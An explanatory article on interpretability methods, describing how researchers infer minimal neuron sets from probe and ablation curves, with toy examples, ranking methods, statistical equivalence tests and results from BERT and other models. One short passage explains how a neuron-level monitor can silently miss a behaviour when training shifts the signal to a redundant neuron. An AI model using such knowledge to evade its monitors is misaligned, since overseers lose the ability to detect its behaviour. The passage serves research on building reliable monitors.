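# Inferring minimal neural representations from probing and ablation plateaus

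## The inference from a flat curve to a minimal set of neurons

A neural network processes an input, such as a sentence, in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, one for each neuron, called its activation vector, and the next layer uses that list to compute its own. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, look for the places in these lists that hold a particular piece of information, such as whether a verb is in the past tense or whether a language model is about to give a false answer. Often part of the list is enough. For example, a classifier that receives 4% of the numbers may do as well as one that receives them all, or the network may keep working after a researcher sets a third of a layer to zero. In a plot of performance against the number of neurons kept, the curve rises and then flattens. The curve alone does not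 show that the neurons kept at the point where it flattens are the minimal representation of the information, or that the others have nothing to do with it.

### Neurons, probes and ablation

A neuron is one coordinate of a network's activation vector at a given layer. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2022) uses the word for a single output dimension of any component, and studies choose different components. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) uses the output of whole layers. For BERT, an early transformer language model, that meant 13 layers of 768 dimensions, or 9,984 neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) instead counts activations inside the MLP, the block of a transformer layer that processes each word position separately, so its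 neuron counts are not comparable with those in the 2020 paper.

A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to predict a label, without changing the network. The method came from neuroscience, where researchers decode what a person is seeing from recordings of brain activity. According to *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021), a successful probe shows that the activations are informative about the label, so later computations could use that information, but it does not show that they do.

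In ablation, the researcher interferes with the running network by replacing a neuron's activation with zero (zero ablation), its average (mean ablation) or its value on another input (resampling), and then observes how the output changes.

A made-up layer of four neurons can show most of what can go wrong. Each input sentence is in the past or present tense and is either a question or a statement, with all four combinations equally common.

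| Sentence | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, question | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Past, statement | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Present, question | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Present, statement | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Neurons 1 and 2 are duplicates, and either is enough to determine the tense. Neuron 4 only distinguishes questions from statements. Neuron 3 is the sum of the tense signal and the question signal. A probe on neuron 3 alone has to guess the tense whenever the value is 0, so it is right 75% of the time. But neuron 3 minus neuron 4 is exactly the tense signal, so a probe on both makes no mistakes.

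### Three experiments behind similar curves

A subset curve plots performance against the number of neurons kept. For a ranked curve, the researcher adds neurons from most to least important, as judged by a measure such as the size of their weights in a probe. A random-subset curve averages performance over random choices of neurons at each size. In the four-neuron layer, the ranked curve is at 100% from the first neuron on, while the random-subset curve starts at 81.25% (the mean of 100, 100, 75 and 50) and reaches 100% at two neurons, because every pair determines the tense.

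The plateau is the part of the curve where performance stays within a stated tolerance of its full value. The experimenter chooses the tolerance, and Durrani and colleagues set theirs at half a percentage point of accuracy. A plateau can start with very few neurons; in recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) found several standard scores near their ceiling with about 5% of the neurons, given a good selection method.

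Three quite different experiments produce curves of this shape.

A researcher can train a new probe on each subset of neurons. The resulting curve measures how much information a probe of that type can extract from each subset, including information that the network never uses.

Another option is to train one probe on all the neurons and then mask some of its inputs, usually with zeros. This measures which neurons that particular probe relies on. Suppose the trained probe happens to score each sentence by neuron 3 minus neuron 4. Masking neurons 1 and 2 doesn't affect its accuracy, but masking neurons 3 and 4 reduces it to guessing, even though the two remaining neurons both hold the tense. The difference between masking and retraining is large in real models too. With all of BERT's neurons, the part-of-speech probe of Durrani and colleagues was 96.04% accurate. When they kept the top-ranked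 20% of its inputs and zeroed the rest, accuracy fell to 90.16%. When they trained a new probe on only 400 neurons, 4% of the total, it reached 95.86%. Treating the masked result as a measure of available information would make the information seem far more spread out than it was.

The remaining experiment needs no probe. The researcher ablates neurons in the running network and scores the network's own output, which measures how much the network relies on those neurons. If the later layers of the toy network get the tense only from neuron 2, ablating the other three neurons changes nothing, and ablating neuron 2 ruins the output even though a probe on neuron 1 would still be perfect. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, distinguish information that a representation encodes from information that the model uses. In most of their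 settings with a multilingual version of BERT, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, with no effect on the output.

A single layer can therefore yield three flat curves that point to three different minimal sets. Retrained probes identify either neuron 1 or neuron 2 (the choice is arbitrary), the masked probe identifies neurons 3 and 4, and ablation identifies neuron 2. Each result is correct for the question its method addresses, but it is a mistake to report it as the answer to another method's question.

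### Sufficient, necessary, minimal, smallest

A sufficient set is a set of neurons that keeps performance within tolerance when the experimenter withholds or ablates all the others. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that the entire network is trivially sufficient. A minimal sufficient set stops being sufficient if it loses any one of its neurons. A smallest sufficient set has the fewest neurons of any sufficient set. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call these two properties local and cardinal minimality, and define two other grades of minimality.

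A neuron is necessary if it belongs to every sufficient set. A set of neurons is disabling if removing them together lowers performance below tolerance.

Suppose there are only two neurons, 1 and 2, which are duplicates, and a new probe is trained on each subset. The pair is sufficient but not minimal. Neuron 1 alone is sufficient, minimal and smallest, and so is neuron 2 alone. Neither is necessary, because a probe can use the other, and probing fails only if both are removed. Even a smallest sufficient set can therefore contain no necessary neurons.

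Once neurons 3 and 4 are added back, a minimal sufficient set is not always the smallest one. Neurons 3 and 4 together form a minimal sufficient set, because dropping either lowers accuracy to 75% or 50%, but one of the duplicates is sufficient by itself. Removing the tense from the layer now requires removing three neurons instead of two: both duplicates and either neuron 3 or neuron 4.

If extra neurons never lower performance, a set is disabling exactly when it includes at least one neuron from every sufficient set. Otherwise, some sufficient set would remain intact after the removal and maintain performance. Adolfi and colleagues call a set with this property a necessary circuit. Other authors use "necessary" for any group whose removal does damage, even if no member is necessary on its own. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov,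 Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six MLP neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that, after the article "an", promote words beginning with a vowel. The group passes the paper's test of necessity because ablating all six neurons disrupts most of the sampled predictions. But ablating any one of them does almost no damage, so on this evidence no single neuron in this disabling group is necessary.

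### The argument in premises

The "minimal neuron selection" procedure of Durrani and colleagues illustrates how the inference arises. They train a probe on all neurons, rank the neurons by the probe's weights, train a new probe on the top few, and add 1% of the neurons at a time until accuracy comes within a set tolerance of the original probe's. They use the sizes and positions of the resulting sets to infer where a model holds each linguistic property and how localised it is, though they also remark that a random set might do decently on one of their syntactic tasks. Two years later, Sajjad and colleagues listed the existence of a "small optimal subset of neurons" for any concept among the field's findings.

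1. Performance with the top k neurons is within tolerance of full performance, and it stays there as further neurons join.
2. So the remaining neurons add nothing.
3. So the k neurons are the representation of the information.

The trouble starts with "add nothing", which has two meanings. Let Y be the label, S the activations of the k selected neurons and R those of the rest. The mutual information I(Y; S) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing S reduces uncertainty about Y. By the chain rule,

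I(Y; S, R) = I(Y; S) + I(Y; R | S).

The last term is the information the remaining neurons add once the selected ones are known. A plateau in accuracy is evidence that this term is small, though accuracy is a rough measure of it. Premise 3 also requires I(Y; R), the information the remaining neurons hold by themselves, to be small. With neuron 1 as S and the other three as R, the conditional term is zero, but I(Y; R) is one bit, which is all the information about the tense.

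Premise 3 also adds claims that don't appear earlier in the argument. Calling the k neurons "the representation" implies that no smaller subset of them would be enough, that no other set would work, and that the network uses these neurons. A subset curve made with probes provides no evidence about whether the network uses them.

Each of the usual rival explanations accepts the flat curve and breaks the argument at a particular point:

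- An easy task defeats premise 2 through a ceiling effect, in which the curve goes flat because the task cannot register further information while the neurons still supply it.
- Redundancy, the availability of the same task information from more than one set of neurons, leaves premise 2 true only in its conditional sense and defeats premise 3.
- Correlated neurons, whose activations rise and fall together across inputs, undermine the "the" in premise 3, because a ranking may pick one member of a correlated group and pass over others that would have done nearly as well.
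- A badly chosen ablation spoils premise 1 as evidence, since the flat stretch may come from a replacement value that leaves the relevant signal in place.
- Compensation, also called self-repair, defeats premise 2 for ablation curves: other components change their contribution so as to offset the ablation, and neurons that were doing work look idle.

Two measurements help to tell these apart. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. If it is low, the probe may be memorising instead of finding information in the activations. The complement test removes the selected neurons and trains a new probe on the rest. In the toy layer, a new probe still scores 100% without neuron 1, so the remaining neurons also carry the information needed for the task.

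### Where the difference matters

The weak conclusion, that a few neurons are sufficient, is enough for some purposes. An engineer who wants a classifier that takes little compute doesn't need to know whether other neurons would have worked equally well. Sajjad and colleagues describe work that cut the inputs to such classifiers to less than 10% of the neurons for several tasks while keeping more than 97% of the performance.

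Editing a model to remove an attribute requires a disabling set, whereas a subset curve identifies a sufficient one. In the toy network, zeroing neuron 1 because a probe ranked it first leaves the output unchanged. The distinction matters for reducing bias in models, which Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) hoped would be helped by identifying the neurons responsible for attributes such as gender or race in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, an early paper on ranking neurons with probes.

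A monitor fails less visibly. If a developer watches neuron 1 for an unwanted signal while the network's behaviour depends on neuron 2, the monitor works as long as both neurons carry the same signal. If further training changes neuron 1 but not neuron 2, the behaviour continues and the monitor doesn't flag it.

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a sparse probe to select fewer than 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons as predictors of hallucination, the production of plausible but false answers. In Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, about one neuron in 10,000 was enough to predict hallucination on trivia questions with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for the same number of random neurons. The paper presents these neurons both as a way to detect hallucination and as points of intervention. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues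 (2026) adapted the procedure, with stricter labels, for the same model and a medical variant of it. The neurons they selected predicted hallucination, but the paper's own tests showed that these neurons were not the only place where the signal could be found.

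## Ranking neurons and measuring accuracy at each subset size

A common way to produce a ranked curve is minimal neuron selection, a three-step procedure from Durrani and colleagues. In their part-of-speech experiment, a probe assigns each word of annotated English text one of 44 tags, such as plural noun or past-tense verb.

1. Train a linear probe on all the neurons. The probe computes a score for each tag as a weighted sum of the activations, and training looks for the weights θ that minimise

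   L(θ) = −Σᵢ log P_θ(tᵢ | wᵢ) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

   where P_θ(tᵢ | wᵢ) is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct tag tᵢ of word wᵢ. The second term adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes many of them to zero. The third adds up their squares, which discourages large weights and tends to share weight among similar neurons. The two penalties together are known as elastic net.
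2. Rank the neurons. For each tag, sort them by the absolute size of their weights, then merge the 44 lists by taking the heaviest neurons of every tag first.
3. Train new probes on the top N neurons, with N growing by 1% of the neurons each time, until accuracy is within tolerance.

Someone has to choose λ₁ and λ₂, and the ranking depends on them. Durrani and colleagues automated the choice with a score:

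S(λ₁, λ₂) = 0.5 (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 (A_free − A_pen)

A_top is the trained probe's accuracy when all but the top-ranked 20% of its inputs are set to zero, and A_bottom is the same for the lowest-ranked 20%. A_free is the accuracy of a probe trained without the penalties, and A_pen is the accuracy of one trained with them. The search therefore favours penalties that widen the gap between A_top and A_bottom without reducing accuracy much. The whole procedure took 12 hours on average on one graphics card.

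Antverg and Belinkov noticed that the merging in step 2 of the original algorithm gives every label an equal share of the places in the ranking. If ten neurons matter for label A and two for label B, the first ten places go to five neurons for each label, so three useless neurons outrank five useful ones. Antverg and Belinkov switched to averaging each neuron's absolute weight over all labels, which worked better in their early experiments.

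### Why nobody tries every subset

The procedure tests only the top neurons in a single ranking, so it would miss a smaller set that does equally well but whose neurons are scattered down the ranking.

There are too many subsets of neurons to test them all. A layer of 768 neurons has about 2 × 10²² subsets of ten neurons, and a computer that trained and scored a million probes a second would need almost 600 million years to test them. For subsets of 400 out of BERT's 9,984 neurons, the count has more than 700 digits. A fast method that always finds the best subset of a given size is also unlikely to exist, because the problem is NP-hard. Such a method would lead to fast methods for many other problems for which nobody has found one.

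The obvious compromise is greedy selection, which starts with the best single neuron and repeatedly adds whichever neuron helps the set most. Even this takes a lot of computation if every candidate set needs its own probe. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) estimated in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* that choosing 50 of 768 neurons this way would require training roughly 38,400 probes for a single grammatical property.

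Greedy selection can also miss the best set. Suppose the duplicates in the four-neuron layer, neurons 1 and 2, are replaced with one noisy neuron that matches the tense in 90% of sentences. Greedy selection takes the noisy neuron first, because neuron 3 alone is right only 75% of the time and neuron 4 only 50%. It then adds neuron 3, which brings accuracy to 95%, and neuron 4, which brings it to 100%. Neurons 3 and 4 reach 100% without the noisy neuron, so the greedy curve flattens at three neurons when two are enough.

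### Five ways to choose the neurons

All practical methods are approximate, or exact only within limits. They differ in what the researcher must supply and in the kind of answer they produce.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | Activations, labels, one trained probe | A ranking of all neurons |
| Greedy selection with a Gaussian probe | Activations, labels, an assumption about how activations are distributed | A ranking in which each place depends on the neurons already chosen |
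| Difference of class means | Activations, labels | A ranking that scores each neuron separately |
| k-sparse probe | Activations, labels, a size k | A set of at most k neurons, with a probe for them |
| Mapping entropy | Activations, a size | A set of that size, chosen without reference to any label |

**Greedy selection with a Gaussian probe.** Torroba Hennigen and colleagues made greedy selection affordable with a probe that needs training only once. For each label v, such as "past", it models the activations h as a multivariate Gaussian with mean μ_v and covariance matrix Σ_v, and then applies Bayes' rule:

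p(v | h) = p(h | v) p(v) / Σ_v′ p(h | v′) p(v′)

To get the probe for a subset without retraining, the researchers deleted the other neurons' entries from μ_v and their rows and columns from Σ_v. They fitted the Gaussians on one part of the data, chose neurons by the probability the probe gave to the correct labels on a second part, and measured performance on a third, so that chance patterns in the test data could not affect which neurons they chose. Across 36 languages, the gains from adding neurons became small after about 35 of the 768 neurons in the last layer of multilingual BERT.

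Real activations are often not Gaussian, and the probe gets worse as it receives more neurons that violate its Gaussian assumption. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues dealt with this by reporting, for each set of neurons, the best score of any of its subsets. This is a valid lower bound on the information present, but a curve built this way can never fall, so it shows a plateau where the raw curve declines. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, a later paper, introduces another probe that uses a single set of parameters for every combination of neurons.

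**Difference of class means.** Antverg and Belinkov proposed a ranking that involves no probe at all, which they named Probeless. For each label z they compute q(z), the average activation vector of the words with that label, and score the neurons by

r = Σ_{z,z′} |q(z) − q(z′)|

with one entry of r for each neuron. This takes only averaging and sorting. In the original four-neuron layer, neurons 1, 2 and 3 tie for first place, since each differs by 2 on average between past and present, although neuron 3 by itself gets a quarter of the sentences wrong. Neuron 4 scores zero, and the ranking has no way to register that it becomes valuable next to neuron 3. The score also depends on scale: multiplying neuron 3 by ten would put it first without adding any information.

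**Sparse probes.** In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) fixed the number of neurons in advance. Their k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights. They trained these probes on MLP activations from seven Pythia language models to detect over 100 features of text, such as whether a passage is in French. They picked the k neurons with two methods of their own. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, and repeats on the remaining neurons until only k are left. Optimal sparse probing uses an algorithm that can prove its set is the best for a given training objective, but this is feasible only for small k.

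The proof made surprisingly little difference. The table below gives F1 scores (which combine precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) on held-out data, averaged over models and features, using the best layer for each.

| How the k neurons were chosen | k = 1 | k = 8 | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of class means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Weights of a probe with an L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
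| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The optimal method searched only the 50 neurons with the largest differences of means, and it often hit its one-minute time limit. Its guarantee also applies to the training data. The result therefore shows only that a crude ranking was competitive on these features, and isn't evidence that choosing a subset is easy. Gurnee and colleagues say they first narrowed the neurons to the 1,024 with the largest differences of means in all their experiments. If the neurons in the random row came from that pool, they are a stronger baseline than neurons drawn from the whole layer would be.

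For compound words such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues also plotted the probe's loss against k. The loss fell steadily until a kink, where it stopped falling, and they thought the kink might indicate how many neurons the model really uses for the feature. This again infers the size of a representation from a flat curve. Sparse probes are a weak basis for that inference because, as they acknowledge, a probe that selects as few neurons as possible may omit important ones that are redundant in its data. Some curves also had no early kink. For example, performance at distinguishing true from false factual statements kept improving until about 1,024 neurons.

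**Mapping entropy.** Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, dispensed with labels. They reduce each activation to its sign, so that every input produces a pattern φ of pluses and minuses across the layer, and count how often each pattern occurs, p(φ). Keeping only some neurons makes certain patterns indistinguishable. To measure the loss, they pool the probability of the patterns that have merged, share it out equally among them to get p̄(φ), and compare the result with the original:

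S_map = Σ_φ p(φ) log [p(φ) / p̄(φ)]

The best set of a given size is the one with the smallest S_map. It was possible to check every set with ten hidden neurons, but the search with 25 or 30 used simulated annealing, a random search that gradually becomes more selective.

They tested the method on a case with a known answer, a "student" network whose ten hidden neurons were five copies each of the two neurons in a "teacher" network. When the copies were exact, the method kept one of each kind. When the copies differed even slightly, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best pair was two copies of the same teacher neuron. In a student that learned from the teacher through training, the selected sets represented both teacher neurons equally only when they contained at least four neurons. The method responds to any variation among neurons, whether or not the task needs it, so the size at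 which its curve levels off is a poor guide to the size of a minimal set for a particular label.

The selected sets were still useful for prediction. In a network with 30 hidden neurons that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, sets of roughly 3 to 12 neurons usually did much better than most random sets of the same size, but the advantage faded for larger sets. Mele and colleagues left comparison with label-based rankings for later work, so how much accuracy is lost by ranking without labels is unknown.

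The last two methods return a separate set for each size, and a larger set need not contain the smaller ones. In a synthetic task of Mele and colleagues, the trained network had two groups of 15 hidden neurons, either of which could do the classification alone. When the sets were very small, the best ones came almost entirely from one group, but the best sets of ten or more neurons came almost entirely from the other. An accuracy curve drawn through such sets looks like one from a ranking, but moving to a larger size can replace all the neurons instead of adding one.

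### How much the methods agree

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared the top neurons that different methods chose for parts of speech in BERT. Up to 66% of the neurons chosen by difference of means and by elastic-net weights were the same. A probe with only the squared penalty shared at most 29% of its neurons with any other method, and the Gaussian ranking agreed with the other methods only slightly more than random selection did.

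Fan and colleagues treat agreement between methods as a sign of quality, by analogy with voting, but concede that similar methods could outvote a better one. A more basic difficulty in looking for a minimal set is that two methods can disagree completely and both be right if the layer contains several sufficient sets. The Gaussian ranking may be an example. It was the outlier in Fan and colleagues' vote, yet it was the best ranking for small sets in Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, which used a multilingual model and other grammatical properties.

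### Masking and retraining give different curves

On all four tasks that Durrani and colleagues tried with BERT, masking the first probe's inputs reduced accuracy more than training a new probe did. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, semantic tagging (73 word-meaning categories), chunking (dividing sentences into phrases) and CCG supertagging (assigning each word one of 1,272 detailed grammatical categories).

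| Accuracy (%) | Part of speech | Semantic tags | Chunking | CCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 96.04 | 92.09 | 95.01 | 92.16 |
| Top 20%, rest masked | 90.16 | 84.32 | 89.01 | 75.13 |
| Random 20%, rest masked | 28.45 | 64.28 | 75.83 | 71.11 |
| Bottom 20%, rest masked | 16.86 | 59.02 | 66.82 | 59.13 |
| New probe on top neurons only | 95.86 | 92.12 | 94.99 | 92.36 |
| Share of neurons in the new probe | 4% | 4% | 10% | 15% |

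The gap is widest on CCG. The ranking looks nearly worthless under masking, because the top neurons score only four points higher than randomly selected neurons. But a new probe trained on even fewer of those top neurons matches the accuracy of the full probe.

Apart from overfitting and the effect of the penalties, the retrained curve lies on or above the masked one and reaches its plateau with fewer neurons. This is because a masked linear probe is itself a linear probe on the remaining neurons, so retraining can choose the same weights or better ones. The masked probe's weights suit a sum with thousands of other terms, and removing those terms can shift every score. In an extreme case, Mele and colleagues removed hidden neurons from their synthetic classifier. Without a correction, accuracy would have been close to 50%, with nearly every example of one class on the wrong side of the threshold.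 Readjusting a single number, the output bias, made the smaller networks work again.

The masked rows are also not a fully independent check on the ranking. The search for λ₁ and λ₂ favors values that produce a large difference between the top and bottom 20% under masking, so some of that difference results from how λ₁ and λ₂ were selected.

The table doesn't include a new probe trained on random neurons, but Fan and colleagues report comparable results. They trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each part of speech on single layers of BERT, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so guessing gives 50%. With 100 random neurons out of 768, accuracy averaged 92%, compared with 95% to 98% for the top 100 neurons from four different rankings. With 30 neurons, it was 81% for random neurons and 91% to 95% for ranked ones. This suggests that almost any 100 neurons can give most of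 the accuracy that the ranked curve reaches by that size.

### When a bad ranking beats a good one

Even with retraining, accuracy at a given size depends both on which neurons the probe receives and on how well that kind of probe can use them. If the same method provides both the ranking and the probe, as was common practice, the curve cannot show how much each factor contributes. Antverg and Belinkov call this their first pitfall.

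To separate the effect of the ranking from that of the probe, they tested every ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian probe. The data covered nine languages and 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense, gender and number, though not every language has every attribute. With activations from layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT, this made 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. For each combination, they used three rankings (linear probe weights, greedy Gaussian selection and Probeless), the same three in reverse, and a random order. They trained both probes on all seven rankings at every subset size up to 150 neurons, which gave 14 accuracy curves per combination.

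The curves fell into three patterns:

- In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, whichever probe was in use. This is what one would hope for.
- In the second pattern, the Gaussian probe was so strong that, beyond a certain size, it did better with random neurons, or even with a ranking in reverse, than the linear probe did with its own ranking. Part of speech in Hindi at layer 12 is an example.
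- In the third, the Gaussian probe failed early. The linear probe with a random or reversed ranking overtook the Gaussian probe with its own best neurons, as happened for animacy in Russian at layer 2. The Gaussian probe's accuracy sometimes fell below what constant guessing of the commonest label would achieve.

Antverg and Belinkov attribute the second pattern largely to memorisation, since the Gaussian probe had lower selectivity throughout, and the third to non-Gaussian activations. Neither cause depends on the order of the neurons. They saw very similar results in XLM-R, another multilingual model.

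With the probe held fixed, a ranking usually gave higher accuracy than a random order, which usually gave higher accuracy than the same ranking in reverse. But a ranking did not always give the highest accuracy with its own method's probe, nor a probe with its own method's ranking. For example, the linear probe was more accurate on small sets with the Gaussian ranking than with the ranking from its own weights, which became better only on larger sets. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that greedy selection finds a few very informative neurons and then misses good combinations.

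The third pattern is the most troublesome for interpreting a plateau. The Gaussian method's curve levels off or declines even though the linear probe's curves show that the remaining neurons carry more information. Someone who saw only the Gaussian curve would naturally conclude that those neurons add nothing.

### The curves to plot

An experiment should plot at least three accuracy curves over the same range of subset sizes, one each for ranked, random and reversed neuron order. Each point needs a newly trained probe of a different type from the one that produced the ranking. A ranking from linear weights, for instance, needs a Gaussian probe or a small neural network, whereas a Probeless ranking can be paired with any probe. The random curve should average many draws and show their spread, because a single draw may be lucky. The data used to choose neurons should be separate from the data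 used for the final scores, as in Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' experiment.

For the original four-neuron layer, with the neurons ranked in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, a linear probe gives these accuracies:

| Neurons kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random | 81.25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversed | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The reversed curve shows that the two lowest-ranked neurons determine the tense between them, which nobody could tell from the ranked curve alone.

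If the reversed curve extends to the full layer, it also includes the complement test for every ranked set. In a layer of 768 neurons, the reversed set of 668 is everything except the top 100. Antverg and Belinkov's curves stop at 150 neurons, so they don't reach that point.

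## Deciding whether the curve is flat and where the plateau begins

After plotting the curves, a researcher has to decide where the ranked one stops rising. Picking the smallest set of neurons whose accuracy is not significantly below the full layer's makes the answer depend on the size of the test set. With less test data, a drop in accuracy is harder to detect, so the plateau seems to begin earlier.

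### A drop too small to detect

Suppose a probe on all the neurons in a layer and a new probe on the top 50 classify the same 1,000 test items. Only the full probe is right on 22 items, only the smaller one is right on 18, and they are both right or both wrong on the other 960. The smaller probe's accuracy is therefore 0.4 percentage points lower. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for comparing two classifiers on the same items, uses only the 40 disagreements, and a split of 22 to 18 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5).

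Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, used McNemar's test to check how much data a comparison of two probes needs. When a pilot study shows a gap of only about half a point, they suggest defaulting to the hypothesis that the probes don't differ and repeating the comparison on subsamples to make sure. But a test on a subsample is even less likely than one on the whole sample to detect a small drop.

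An interval is more informative. Let b be the number of items that only the full probe gets right, c the number that only the smaller probe gets right, and n the number of items. The loss d and its standard error are

d = (b − c) / n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The 95% interval, d ± 1.96 SE, runs from about −0.8 to 1.6 points, so the smaller probe may be 1.5 points worse.

In an equivalence test, the researcher fixes the tolerance m before seeing the results, assumes that the accuracies differ by at least m, and tries to reject that assumption. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to reject a loss of m or more and one to reject a gain of m or more, and both must succeed. Knopov and Shvai (2026) prove in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* that this is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely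 between −m and m.

| Test items | Only full probe right | Only smaller probe right | 95% interval for the loss | 90% interval for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22 | 18 | −0.84 to 1.64 | −0.64 to 1.44 |
| 10,000 | 220 | 180 | 0.01 to 0.79 | 0.07 to 0.73 |

With 1,000 items, the data don't establish equality within 1 point. With 10,000 items and the same rates of disagreement, they establish it within 1 point but not within half a point. The drop would also now be significant by McNemar's test (p = 0.046). These results are compatible because the drop is probably real and probably smaller than a point.

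To show that a set is sufficient, only the upper end of the interval matters, because the set is still sufficient if the smaller probe does better. A researcher can also report the smallest tolerance that the data would support, as *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) does in comparing two medical image classifiers. In the example, this tolerance would be 1.44 points with 1,000 items and 0.73 with 10,000. Readers can then compare it with their own tolerance.

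*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) uses a weaker definition of "equivalence". It treats a circuit, a part of a network thought to perform a task, as equivalent to the full model if each is equally likely to outperform the other. A circuit could meet this criterion by doing slightly better than the model half the time and much worse the other half.

### How many items and how many runs

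The test needs more items the more often the two probes disagree. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a planning formula for comparing a compressed language model with the original:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) √p / m)²

where p is the share of items that exactly one of the two gets right. With p = 0.04 and a tolerance of 1 point, n is about 2,470. Singh presents this as the number that gives two equally accurate models an 80% chance of passing. That is right if only a loss counts against the smaller model. In the two-sided test both ends of the interval have to fit, so the chance is about 60%, and 80% takes about 3,430 items. If the smaller probe truly loses 0.4 points, there are only 0.6 points to spare, and the number rises to about 6,900. Halving the tolerance multiplies any requirement for equally accurate probes by four.

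Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons from public records. In 145 of them the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right. So a probe on a subset of neurons may not make the same decisions as the full probe, even if their accuracy is equal.

These formulas assume that the items are independent, but words from the same sentence are not. A probe that fails on one construction may get several neighbouring words wrong. The part-of-speech test set of Durrani and colleagues has 1,963 sentences, and an interval computed from it should come from resampling whole sentences.

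Retraining adds variation that a larger test set can't remove. If each of r runs has its own test sample, Knopov and Shvai show that the variance of the average score is (σ² + v)/r, where σ² is the variance between runs and v, the only term a larger test set reduces, comes from the choice of test items. In an earlier experiment by Knopov, two training methods scored within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1. With two runs per method and a tolerance of 0.01, the chance of establishing equivalence was about 3%. Raising it to 80% would have required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical.

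A linear probe trained to convergence depends little on its random starting point. But a different sample of training sentences gives it different weights and can change the ranking, so each new run should use a new training sample.

### The size of the set depends on the tolerance

Durrani and colleagues searched for a minimal set in BERT at two tolerances. The losses below are on the test set, and a minus sign means the smaller probe did better.

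| Task | Neurons at a tolerance of 0.5 | Loss (points) | Neurons at a tolerance of 2 | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 | 0.18 | 250 | 2.34 |
| Semantic tags | 400 | −0.03 | 250 | 0.65 |
| Chunking | 1,000 | 0.02 | 600 | 1.48 |
| CCG supertagging | 1,500 | −0.20 | 698 | 0.43 |

Raising the tolerance from 0.5 to 2 points cuts the number of neurons needed for CCG by more than half. CCG still needs more neurons than part-of-speech tagging, but the ratio falls from 3.75 to 2.8. A statement such as "the model stores syntax in 1,500 neurons" is therefore incomplete without the tolerance.

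The losses don't match the tolerances very well either. The 250 part-of-speech neurons lose more than the 2 points allowed. The 698 CCG neurons lose no more than half a point, yet the set chosen at that tolerance has more than twice as many neurons. One likely reason is that the search and the final scores used different data. The size at which the search stops is an estimate, so it needs an uncertainty interval.

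The purpose of the experiment should determine the tolerance. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* allows a difference of three images in a hundred because a doctor reviews the classifier's output. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which compares linear with nonlinear probes on ten models, sets its margin at twice the difference it already tolerates among the best layers. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the tolerance on a practical requirement or a known noise level rather than a round number.

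Two rules from neuroscience don't use a tolerance, and both can mislead. *Condition-Dependent Noise Correlations without Condition-Dependent Spike Counts* removed neurons in order of importance until the 95% interval for accuracy first included the chance level of 12.5%, and classified all the neurons removed up to then as selective. Under this rule, an accuracy of 18% counts as chance with 100 trials but not with 1,000, so the number of "selective" neurons depends on the number of trials.

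The other rule relies on the slope. For recordings from the hippocampus, *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity* fits the curve

I(n) = I₀ n / (1 + n/N)

where I is the inverse of the mean squared decoding error and n the number of neurons. It reports the size at which the slope has fallen to 5% of its initial value, which is about 3.47N. At that size, however, the fitted curve has reached only 78% of its ceiling. A curve can look nearly flat well before it gets close to its final value.

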